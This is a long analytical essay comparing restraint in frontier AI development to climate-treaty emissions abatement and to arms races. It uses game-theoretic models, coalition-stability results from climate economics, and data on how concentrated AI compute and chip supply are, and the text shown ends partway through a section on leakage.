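# Whether Restraint in Frontier AI Development Resembles Emissions Abatement or an Arms Race

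## What is meant by restraint, by emissions abatement and by an arms race?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI systems of the day. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Since 2023 many researchers, and lately many employees of those companies, have asked for development to slow down. How risky it is for a company or a country to slow down depends on what its rivals do. People who write about this problem tend to compare it to one of two older ones, emissions abatement or an arms race.

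Some compare AI with climate change. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* calls the two challenges similar and draws lessons from the climate treaties. On this view, slowing AI is like burning less coal. The country that does it bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit, so each country would rather another went first.

Others compare it with disarming in front of an enemy. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejects a pause because "unilateral disarmament does not work". Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes and disputes a Microsoft executive who said that Chinese institutions would not slow down just because American ones did, and that Americans should see the contest as they once saw the competition with Russia.

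The choice of comparison matters because holding back alone is much more dangerous in an arms race. A country that cuts its emissions while others do not loses some money and helps the climate a little, but one that disarms alone may be unable to defend itself against the others.

### What holding back consists of

Restraint means deliberately developing AI capability more slowly than one could, anywhere from a slower pace to a full pause. The best-known proposals are for a pause, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In March 2023, an open letter signed by more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In October 2025, another statement called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every economically relevant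 field) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. A slower pace is a smaller request than either. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies used the word "pacing" in the title of their statement, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites.

A cap on training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, limits an input to AI development rather than its pace. Such a cap is attractive for practical reasons, because AI capability has no agreed unit, as emissions do in tonnes, and the essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) describes compute as one of the few inputs that outsiders can measure.

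A developer can also shift resources from capability to safety research. OpenAI once committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in 2024 and never kept the commitment, according to press reports cited in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). This form of restraint is the hardest to define because some safety work also makes systems more capable, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

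Most advocates ask for restraint on condition that others join. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of protests for a pause, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would sign too. The charge of unilateral disarmament therefore doesn't fit these proposals, though it would still be relevant if the other side might not keep its word.

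The players are companies and states. A company that holds back gives up sales and perhaps its place in the market, while a state gives up economic growth and perhaps military power. A government can bind every company on its territory by law, as it binds factories with pollution rules, but no authority can bind governments in the same way. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, like other scholars of international relations, calls this condition anarchy. In practice, competition between companies and competition between states overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on simulated AI races, some purely between companies and some directly between states, but in most games states competed through their companies.

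### Public goods and positional gains

Abatement means cutting greenhouse-gas emissions below what a country would otherwise emit. Economists treat the resulting stable climate as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and her doing so leaves no less light for him.

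Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it, like a housemate who enjoys a clean kitchen but never cleans it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes goods that require people to contribute something from goods that require them to refrain from something, such as polluting. Slowing AI is a form of refraining, while paying for safety research is a contribution.

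Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to both companies and states. A company pays for its own safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, and each actor may spend too little in the hope that others will spend enough. Blomquist and colleagues also count a low risk of world war as a global public good, like a stable climate. Arms control therefore supplies a public good too, so the comparisons with emissions abatement and with an arms race must differ in some other way.

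Much of the difference between emissions abatement and an arms race lies in positional gain, a benefit that comes from being ahead of rivals, so that one side's gain is another's loss. Someone who stands up at a concert sees better because the people behind see worse, and once everybody is standing, nobody sees better than before. Warships are similar, since they are useful mainly by comparison with other people's warships. A private gain does not depend on rank. For example, coal gives a country electricity whatever its neighbours burn. AI offers both kinds of gain, and writers disagree about the proportions.

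### Four games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe these situations compactly. Two players, A and B, each either hold back or race. In the climate version, holding back means abating and racing means polluting as before. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and each cell lists A's rank first. The ranks show only the order of preference, so a 4 may be slightly or vastly better than a 3.

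In a **prisoner's dilemma** each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each gains by informing on the other, but both would do better if both kept silent.

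In an **assurance game**, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The hunters in the story can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit. Nobody gains by leaving if the others stay, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to go after the rabbit. Both 4, 4 and 2, 2 are therefore stable, meaning that no player gains by changing course alone.

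In **chicken** mutual racing is the worst outcome for both.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than collide. Oye notes that repeated play tends to help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt but may hurt it in chicken, since a driver who refuses to swerve earns a reputation that makes others swerve later.

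In **deadlock** both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Diplomacy cannot help here, because an agreement to hold back would leave both sides worse off by their own ranking. Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses this ranking in each round. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each, while a lone unsafe developer earns 2.4 and its safe rival 0.6. Only the risk of ruin, which accumulates over the rounds, can make the race as a whole a dilemma.

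Most accounts treat climate change as a prisoner's dilemma. The textbook CORE Econ, in *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, presents US–China climate policy both that way and as a coordination game. In *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, DeCanio and Fremstad (2013) went through all 144 possible two-by-two games and kept the 25 in which each side's pollution hurts the other and both prefer mutual abatement to mutual pollution. The second condition excludes Deadlock by assumption. They argue that which of the 25 applies depends mostly on how bad governments believe the damage could be, and that if it threatens civilisation, the problem is one of assurance.

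Arms races have no such settled model. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and Oye warns that an observer of conflict should suspect deadlock before looking for a missed bargain. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, reject the game of chicken as a model of a continuing arms race because it is too unstable. They also apply these labels to each state's preferences separately, so one state can be in a prisoner's dilemma while its rival is in deadlock.

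Researchers disagree about which game describes an AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to attack it, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI safety, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Watching how the players behave will not quickly show which is right, since mutual racing is a stable outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and deadlock.

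### Action and reaction

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up their forces in response to one another, because each side's build-up makes the other less secure. Jervis calls the underlying problem the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that want only security still drive each other into competition.

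Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian–Afghan border. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have spent the money. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

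Pollution works differently from an arms race. Suppose two states have 100 warships each and feel safe only when their fleets are equal. If one adds 20, the other builds 20 to catch up, and both have paid for ships that made neither of them safer. Now suppose that one of two countries burns more coal. The other suffers from the extra warming, but it cannot repair the harm by burning more coal itself. It may keep polluting for cheap power, but its neighbour's emissions give it no new reason to. Emitters also do not want others to suffer. The damage abroad is a by-product, and a coal plant would be worth just as much to its owner if its smoke hurt nobody, whereas a weapon is valuable because it can do harm.

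The distinction between emissions abatement and an arms race is not perfectly sharp, because a climate game can also involve positional motives. When DeCanio and Fremstad explain why climate policy might be a prisoner's dilemma, they imagine two great powers that each care most about not losing economic and military strength relative to the other.

In the AI debate, "race" can also mean a contest with a finishing line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word only in this sense, and place the line at a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to dominate everyone else. Advocates of racing expect this advantage to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive field. An arms race of the naval kind has no finishing line. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which concerns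 military AI and predates today's systems, denies that an AI arms race exists, but adds that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

### Where the two comparisons part

The most visible difference between emissions and frontier AI is the number of producers. Nearly every country emits greenhouse gases. Perlo (2025) observes in *After Paris* that only a few nations control frontier AI, and that India, Russia or Brazil will probably never matter to it as they do to emissions. Oye expects cooperation to become harder as the number of participants grows, so on this count it should be easier for AI.

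The kind of gain at stake may make AI restraint less like emissions abatement. Washington and Beijing argued for years over whether China should count as a developing country under the climate treaties, but Perlo finds that this dispute involved nothing like the national-security rivalry surrounding AI. In the United States, politicians in both parties voice that rivalry. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz on outracing China and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer on the danger of falling behind it "everywhere".

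A first-mover advantage is the lasting benefit of reaching a capability before anyone else, and it has no real counterpart in climate policy. *Why AGI is not like climate change* contrasts decades of small, reversible decisions about emissions with an AI race that, in the most pessimistic models, has only a single round. Jervis recalls a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would be a catastrophe.

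The risk of a shared catastrophe makes restraint in AI more like emissions abatement. Roussel and colleagues treat the loss of control over a superintelligent system as a public harm that would fall on both the developer and its rival, so a country might win the race and still be ruined by the system it built.

The remaining feature is how quickly a party can detect cheating and respond to it. Oye argues that cooperation based on reciprocity requires each party to be able to tell whether the other has kept its word and to reply in kind. Cheating is probably harder to detect in AI development than in nuclear testing, because nuclear tests shake the ground, while AI training happens inside data centres and produces a file. How much this matters depends on how much harm the cheating does before the other side can respond. Jervis writes that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to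 see what the other does, but one that cannot has a reason to move first.

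## What does climate theory predict about who joins an agreement and who keeps to it?

An agreement to slow AI would have to attract the countries that matter and then hold them to their word. Economists have studied both problems in climate treaties since the early 1990s. Since nobody can compel a government, a climate treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members join and keep to it out of their own interest. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, analysed two models of such treaties, and in both, a treaty among many countries achieved little more than no treaty. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reviews the theory that followed and credits Carraro and Siniscalco, among others, with a similar result in 1993.

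### A treaty among ten countries

The argument is easiest to follow in a linear model, in which each country either abates or doesn't. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose there are N identical countries. Abating costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b, where b < c < Nb. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Whatever the others do, a country that stops abating saves c and loses only b, but all of them are better off if all abate than if none do, because c is less than Nb.

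Suppose k of the countries sign a treaty and decide together whether to abate. If they all abate, each receives kb and pays c, so they abate only if kb is at least c. Let k* be the smallest k that meets this condition.

Take N = 10, b = 1 and c = 3.5. Three signatories would each receive 3 and pay 3.5, so they would do nothing. Four would each receive 4 and pay 3.5, which leaves 0.5. So k* = 4, and this coalition is stable, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. If one of the four left, the other three would stop abating and the leaver would end up with 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider already gets 4 without paying anything. If it joined, it would receive 5, pay 3.5 and keep 1.5, so it stays out. (Coalitions of one or two that do nothing are stable too, but only because one more member would change nothing.)

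If all ten countries abated, each would gain 6.5. But a country that left the agreement would gain 9, because the other nine would still find abating worthwhile and would not stop in response. The agreement would therefore not last. Agreements with five to nine members would fail for the same reason.

A higher cost makes the coalition larger. If c = 9.5, the agreement benefits its members only if all ten countries join, so all ten do, but each gains only 0.5.

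| Cost of abating (c) | Signatories (k*) | Gain per signatory | Gain per outsider | Gain per country if all abated | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 100% |

In this model, agreements therefore attract many members only when they matter little. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, a 1999 colloquium paper, Barrett finds the same pattern in a wider class of games and calls it depressing.

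The size of the coalition depends on c and b but not on N. Each country that abates adds Nb − c to the world's total gain, so the treaty achieves k*/N of the gain from full cooperation. With 100 countries instead of ten, and b and c as in the first example, there would still be four signatories, and they would achieve 4 percent of the possible gain. Each signatory also gains less than b. If they gained b or more, one could leave and the rest would still find abating worthwhile, so one would leave.

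### When countries choose how much to abate

Real countries decide how much to abate, and each further tonne usually costs more than the last. Harstad finds that at most three countries join an agreement in the standard model with this feature.

To see why, we can choose units that set the model's two constants to 1. Each member of a coalition of m countries then abates m − 1 units more than it would alone, at a net cost to itself of half the square of that number. In a coalition of four, each member abates 3 extra units at a net cost of 4.5 and receives 9 from the other three, for a gain of 4.5. If one member leaves, the other three cut back to 2 extra units each, which gives it 6 without any extra abatement of its own, so it leaves. In a coalition of three, staying and leaving are both worth 2, so the coalition just holds.

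The constants cancel in this comparison, so the limit of three members applies whether the damage is mild or severe. Many real treaties have far more than three members, a contradiction economists call the paradox of international agreements.

Harstad describes several ways out of the paradox. With differently shaped costs and benefits, the coalition can be large. Several coalitions may also exist side by side. The standard model also assumes that when one country leaves, the others stay. If countries instead think ahead, and can leave but not rejoin, a coalition of four still fails, because one can leave and the other three will stay together. But a coalition of five holds, because each member knows that if it left, the remaining four would lose another member and shrink to three. By the same reasoning, the next stable sizes are eight, 13 and 20. The small numbers therefore depend a good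 deal on the assumptions, and the figure of three is best not taken literally.

### Joining and complying

Participation means joining an agreement, and compliance means doing what it requires after joining. Finus (2004) counts a failure to do either as free-riding, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had both kinds of failure.

Kyoto set limits on the emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that very few countries had to cut anything. The United States refused to ratify. China and India joined, but the treaty did not require them to reduce their emissions. Russia's limit was so generous that its 2005 emissions were nearly 29 percentage points below it. Canada was one of the few members that had to make real cuts, having promised to bring emissions 6 percent below their 1990 level. In 2005 they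 were about 25 percent above the 1990 level, and in 2011 Canada withdrew.

When Barrett was writing, nearly every country belonged to the older Framework Convention on Climate Change and all of them complied with it, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. States keep to most of the treaties they sign, but Barrett warned in his 1999 paper that this might only mean they sign treaties that require little of them.

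Economists disagree about whether participation or compliance is the harder problem. Barrett argues that participation is harder because the worst a member can do is behave as though it had never joined, so a penalty large enough to stop countries from leaving will also stop them from cheating. Harstad argues that compliance is probably harder because other countries can see that a country has stayed out and adjust from the start, but a member that cheats benefits from their efforts until they notice.

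In the illustration with four signatories, a member that leaves openly sees its payoff fall from 0.5 to 0, because the others stop cutting emissions at once. A member that stays and secretly pollutes gets 3 a year until the others find out. Barrett is right that cheating differs little from leaving if they find out quickly, but Harstad's point is stronger if they are slow. Harstad also shows that members can sustain only smaller cuts when they are less likely to notice cheating.

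### Punishments that hurt the punisher

Members of a climate treaty can punish a cheat by polluting again themselves. This also hurts them, so the cheat may not believe they will do it.

In the illustration, if one of four signatories leaves, the other three will stop abating, because each would lose 0.5 a year by continuing. If one of ten leaves, the remaining nine will continue, because each gains 5.5 by doing so. Nobody would therefore believe a threat from the nine to stop, even though their stopping would do far more damage.

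Kyoto's penalty had a similar weakness. In 2001 negotiators agreed that a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could insist on a generous one. It could also fail to comply again. Barrett calls such a penalty self-inflicted. Other members could also suspend the offender's right to trade emission permits, but if the offender was a big seller, every buyer would have to pay more for permits. Punishment is easier in trade disputes, because a country can choose tariffs that mainly hurt its opponent.

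Repeated dealings may deter cheating if the members agree to stop abating for good as soon as anyone cheats. The result depends on how much a country values next year's gains compared with this year's. In the coalition of ten with c = 3.5, a cheat gets 9 once and then nothing, while an honest member gets 6.5 every year. Honesty is the better choice if a gain next year is worth at least 28 percent of the same gain now. In the coalition of four, a cheat gets 3 once and an honest member gets 0.5 every year, so the threshold rises to 83 percent. Harstad notes this reversal, in which a large coalition is easier to hold together than a small one once countries can threaten to end all cooperation.

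The reversal depends on the members carrying out the threat. Barrett objects that real parties can renegotiate and often do, as the members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did several times in its first decade. Once a country has cheated, ten countries facing years without abatement would all be better off forgiving the cheat and starting again. Each country knows this beforehand, so the threat doesn't deter cheating.

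A punishment survives renegotiation only if the punishers prefer it to forgiveness. Suppose the cheat must abate for a year while the other members do not. Each punisher then receives b, which is 1 in the illustration. If the members forgave the cheat and all resumed abating, each would receive kb − c. In a coalition of four that is 0.5, so they would rather punish. In a coalition of five it is 1.5, so they would rather forgive. The punishment is credible only if b is at least kb − c, which means k can be at most 1 + c/b. That gives a maximum of four members, the same number as before. If c = 9.5, all ten can be members.

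The condition always holds for two countries, because c is greater than b, but it may fail for three or more. This agrees with Barrett's claim that full cooperation can survive renegotiation between two countries but perhaps not among three. Other penalties could support cooperation among different numbers of countries. Barrett's 1994 paper also used a repeated game with renegotiation as its second model, and the results were no more encouraging than those of the first.

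### From Kyoto to Paris

More countries are willing to join a treaty that requires less of them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, while 37 countries accepted limits under Kyoto. Under Paris, each country sets its own target, and the targets are not legally binding.

Harstad models the change by supposing that countries bargaining over a treaty may weigh other members' interests at only a fraction w of their own. The largest stable coalition has 1 + 2/w members, which is three under a demanding treaty, where w is 1, and 21 if w is one tenth. Each of the 21 abates as much as each of the three, because the larger number of fellow members makes up for the lower weight on each. In this model, every member therefore prefers the less ambitious way of bargaining. Compliance is also easier, because countries gain less by cheating.

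The advantage disappears if too few countries are left to attract. Harstad thinks this is why governments might reasonably have chosen a narrow treaty in the 1990s, when fewer developing economies were large emitters, and a broad one in 2015. He still regards both designs as second best. Barrett adds that free-riding may continue even when every country joins, with each member doing too little.

### What countries do before the talks begin

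The models discussed so far leave out the years before a treaty. Harstad's main model is a dynamic game in which countries decide in every period how much to emit and how much to invest in clean technology. Greenhouse gases and technology both accumulate.

Even without a treaty, countries in this game do worse than a one-off model would suggest. A country that builds windmills will emit less later, so the others feel less need to hold back, emit more and invest less. Each country foresees this and builds fewer windmills. It also emits more today, since the others will respond to a dirtier atmosphere by cleaning up.

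The prospect of negotiations can discourage countries from investing in clean energy. A country with plenty of wind power can cut its emissions cheaply, so others will press it to accept a tight limit, while a country that has invested nothing can argue that cuts would be painful. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Harstad quotes a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders who wanted concessions complained that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already used more renewable energy. Countries that expect a treaty to reduce the damage from climate change also have less reason to invest in reducing it on their own.

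Countries that expect a short treaty may therefore invest so little in technology that all of them end up worse off than if nobody had planned to negotiate. This is more likely when there are many countries and when the technology is expensive and long-lasting. Once countries have invested, though, they all gain by negotiating, so a promise not to negotiate would not be believable. Harstad's remedy is a long agreement with tight limits, which gives countries time and reason to invest after signing.

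The hold-up problem can even help participation. Suppose one country stays out, and the others sign a short treaty in the hope that it will soon come back. All of them invest little in the meantime, which also hurts the absent country, so it may prefer to join at once. Harstad finds that this can support coalitions much larger than three, but only if the remaining members really would choose the short treaty.

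Clean technology also affects compliance, because a country that can get its energy from wind has less to gain by breaking its emission limit. The best self-enforcing treaty may therefore require members to build more clean capacity than would otherwise be efficient, to make cheating less tempting.

### Does climate change fit the model?

All of this assumes that climate change is a free-riding problem. *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*, a June 2026 preprint by Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss, tested that assumption against the record of emissions.

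Banihashemi and colleagues modeled the world as two blocs that each either cooperate or pollute, and that gradually shift toward whichever choice has given the higher payoff. Total emissions are proportional to how much the blocs pollute. The payoffs depend on greed, which is what a bloc gains by polluting while the other cooperates, and fear, which is what it loses by cooperating while the other pollutes. Both are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, only fear in a stag hunt, only greed in chicken, and neither in harmony. The fifth game is a simpler prisoner's dilemma in which greed and fear are equal. The researchers fitted each game twice, once with identical blocs and once with different ones, to global carbon dioxide emissions for every year from 1850 to 2022. They then compared how well the ten models predicted years left out of the fitting.

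Banihashemi and colleagues found that a prisoner's dilemma between two blocs that differ predicted better than the other games they tested. It scored 158.5 on their measure of predictive accuracy, where higher is better, against 76.6 for the better of the two stag hunts and about −268 for harmony. In this model, one bloc produces 79 percent of emissions and pollutes mainly out of greed, while the smaller bloc pollutes mainly out of fear. The researchers cautiously compare the two blocs with the rich and poor parts of the world. They conclude that climate change is a problem of free-riding rather than coordination.

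The evidence against the stag hunt is weaker than those scores suggest. The best-fitting model gives both blocs a probability above 98 percent of cooperating in 1850, but countries emitted little then because they had little industry, not because they were restraining themselves. Players in a stag hunt who start by cooperating have little reason to stop, so a model of this kind was always likely to fit a stag hunt poorly.

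The data also don't clearly distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from chicken. With identical blocs, the two games scored 151.70 and 151.68. With different blocs, the chicken model had two quite separate solutions, and Banihashemi and colleagues left it out of the main ranking because the scores weren't comparable. They acknowledge that a model of two blocs with fixed payoffs cannot represent the rise of China or the formation of coalitions. Their results are therefore evidence about whether countries are tempted to free-ride, not about how many would sign a treaty.

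Aklin and Mildenberger object to the whole approach in a 2020 paper, arguing that evidence of free-riding is lacking in important cases and that climate policy depends on conflicts within each country over who will pay. On this view, a government that fails to tax coal is usually worried about its own miners and power companies, and cares little about what other governments are doing. Banihashemi and colleagues reply that domestic conflict may be how the incentive to free-ride takes effect.

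That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If governments pay little attention to one another, a treaty that changes what other countries do will not change much at home. Both foreign and domestic considerations seem to have mattered in European policy, though their relative weight probably varies by country. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy on condition that other rich countries adopted it too, and dropped it when they refused. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20 percent whatever anyone else did, and by 30 percent if the United States and other industrialised countries did the same.

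Some game theorists think that the Paris Agreement has turned climate policy into an assurance game. In Quartz's 2022 article *Game theory says the Paris Agreement looks like a winner*, economist Parkash Chander compares Kyoto to a prisoner's dilemma. Under Kyoto, a country that cut its emissions stood to lose more if others did not. Under Paris, countries choose targets they can accept, regularly review one another's progress and send money to those for whom cuts are costly. Chander believes that this builds trust and has persuaded companies to invest in cleaner technology. Anders Fremstad, whose work with DeCanio on two-by-two games was discussed earlier, says in the same article that leading on climate brings such large benefits that countries need not wait for one another.

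Oleg Smirnov, a political scientist also quoted by Quartz, doubts this. He sees a mixture of the two games, in which countries share a goal but still gain by letting others do the work. He calculated that if the United States left the agreement, the extra burden would fall largely on China, India, Mexico and Brazil, which would consider that unfair.

The number of countries that have joined the Paris Agreement does not show whether they trust each other. Membership is also nearly universal in Harstad's model, where countries do not trust each other at all and join because they have promised little. A better test would be whether countries do more when others do more. Technology might also change countries' incentives without the treaty. Banihashemi and colleagues observe that if clean energy becomes cheaper than fossil fuel, the temptation to free-ride shrinks and may vanish.

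### Results to test on AI

Applied to frontier AI, the climate results lead to the following expectations:

- An agreement to slow down will keep only as many members as it needs to be worthwhile for them, and the others will go on developing at full speed.
- A modest slowdown will attract more signatories than a pause, but this helps only if there are more developers worth attracting.
- A threat to resume development if someone cheats will work only if resuming would suit those who make it.
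- Cheating will be more tempting than staying out if others take a long time to notice it.
- Developers that expect negotiations will avoid preparing for restraint in ways that would weaken their bargaining position.
- If the players would really prefer to hold back together, reassurance may achieve what penalties cannot.

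## Does having few frontier developers make restraint easier?

In the linear model, a coalition of four achieves almost nothing among 100 countries but most of what is possible among five. Frontier AI has far fewer players than climate policy, so the model's main reason for pessimism may not apply.

### How concentrated emissions and AI are

Computing power for AI is much more concentrated than greenhouse gas emissions. The European Commission's emissions database puts China's share of 2024 emissions at about 29 percent, followed by the United States at 11, India at 8 and the European Union at 6. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers Epoch could identify, and China about 15 percent. These shares are rough because the data covered only a fraction of the world's AI computing power.

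| | Greenhouse-gas emissions, 2024 | Capacity of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | 15% |
| United States | 11% | 75% |
| Both together | 40% | 90% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 10% |

A handful of companies build the leading models, and large technology companies back some of them. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary on cooperation between AI companies, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

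The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print their finest circuits. No fuel has a comparable bottleneck, and the governments that control these companies could use it to restrict the chip supply of a developer that refused to hold back.

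Many more organisations would like to be at the frontier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most of them have no realistic chance of leading. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) predicted this with a winner-takes-all model in which only the most competitive teams choose to take part.

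### The coalition model with two or three players

Suppose there are only two players, with b = 1 and c = 1.5. If both hold back, each receives 2 and gives up 1.5, which leaves 0.5. If one leaves, the other would receive 1 and give up 1.5 by continuing, so it stops too, and both end up with 0. Neither gains by leaving, so k* = 2 and both players take part. The same is true of any two-player version of the model, because c is always more than b and less than 2b.

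As N grows, the coalition stays the same size and covers less of the world:

| Players (N) | Signatories (k*) | Gain per signatory | Gain per outsider | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | – | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |

An agreement between the United States and China would therefore matter much more for AI than for the climate, where 60 percent of emissions would remain even if both countries stopped emitting. Having only two players solves the problem of getting players to join but does little to prevent cheating, since a player that signs and secretly races gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0.5 until the other notices.

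Mancur Olson gave other reasons to expect small groups to cooperate. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that each member of a small group gets a larger share of the benefit, and that one member may even gain enough to provide it alone. He also expected the largest member to carry an unfair share of the burden. In AI that would be the United States, which has the most to give up.

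Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in their 1985 article *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* that cheating is harder to punish in a large group. It is hard to work out who cheated and to punish them without hurting bystanders, and each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else. They treated the number of players as one of three conditions for cooperation. The players also need some common interest and a concern for future dealings, which depends on long time horizons, similar stakes from one round to the next, reliable information and quick feedback.

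An AI race between two players could fail most of those tests if progress is secret and one round matters more than all the rest. The nuclear arms race shows that having only two main players is not enough to ensure restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and by the mid-1980s they together had more than 60,000.

### One defector may be enough

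Climate damage depends on total emissions, so if a country with 1 percent of the world's emissions ignores a treaty, the others can still cut up to 99 percent of the total. The danger from AI may instead depend on the most advanced system in existence. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the chance of disaster depends only on the leading firm's capability, so a firm that is behind doesn't reduce the risk by pausing, and a single firm that passes the danger point puts everyone at risk.

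Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead averages the risk over all developers, so one developer's restraint helps even if the others keep racing. Each assumption probably fits some dangers better than others. If any lab running a powerful system might lose control of it, two such labs are more dangerous than one. If only the most capable system could do irreparable damage, the risk depends only on the leader.

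An agreement between the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a worldwide halt.

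One draft treaty starts with the United States and China but has to reach almost everyone. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the treaty has to cover actors small enough for a climate treaty to ignore.

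The limits are so low because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement fell threefold every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fit under the limit of 10^24 in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict compute and some research on algorithms. Followers can also quickly copy and reverse-engineer the leader's know-how, according to Lawfare. N may therefore be two or three when a pause begins and considerably larger a few years later, when the original members would have to bring in the newcomers or abandon the pause.

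### Leakage

When one country taxes carbon, some of its steel and cement production may move to countries that don't. Its lower demand for fuel also reduces the world price, so others burn more. Economists call this carbon leakage, and most of their estimates fall between 5 and 30 percent of the country's emissions cut.

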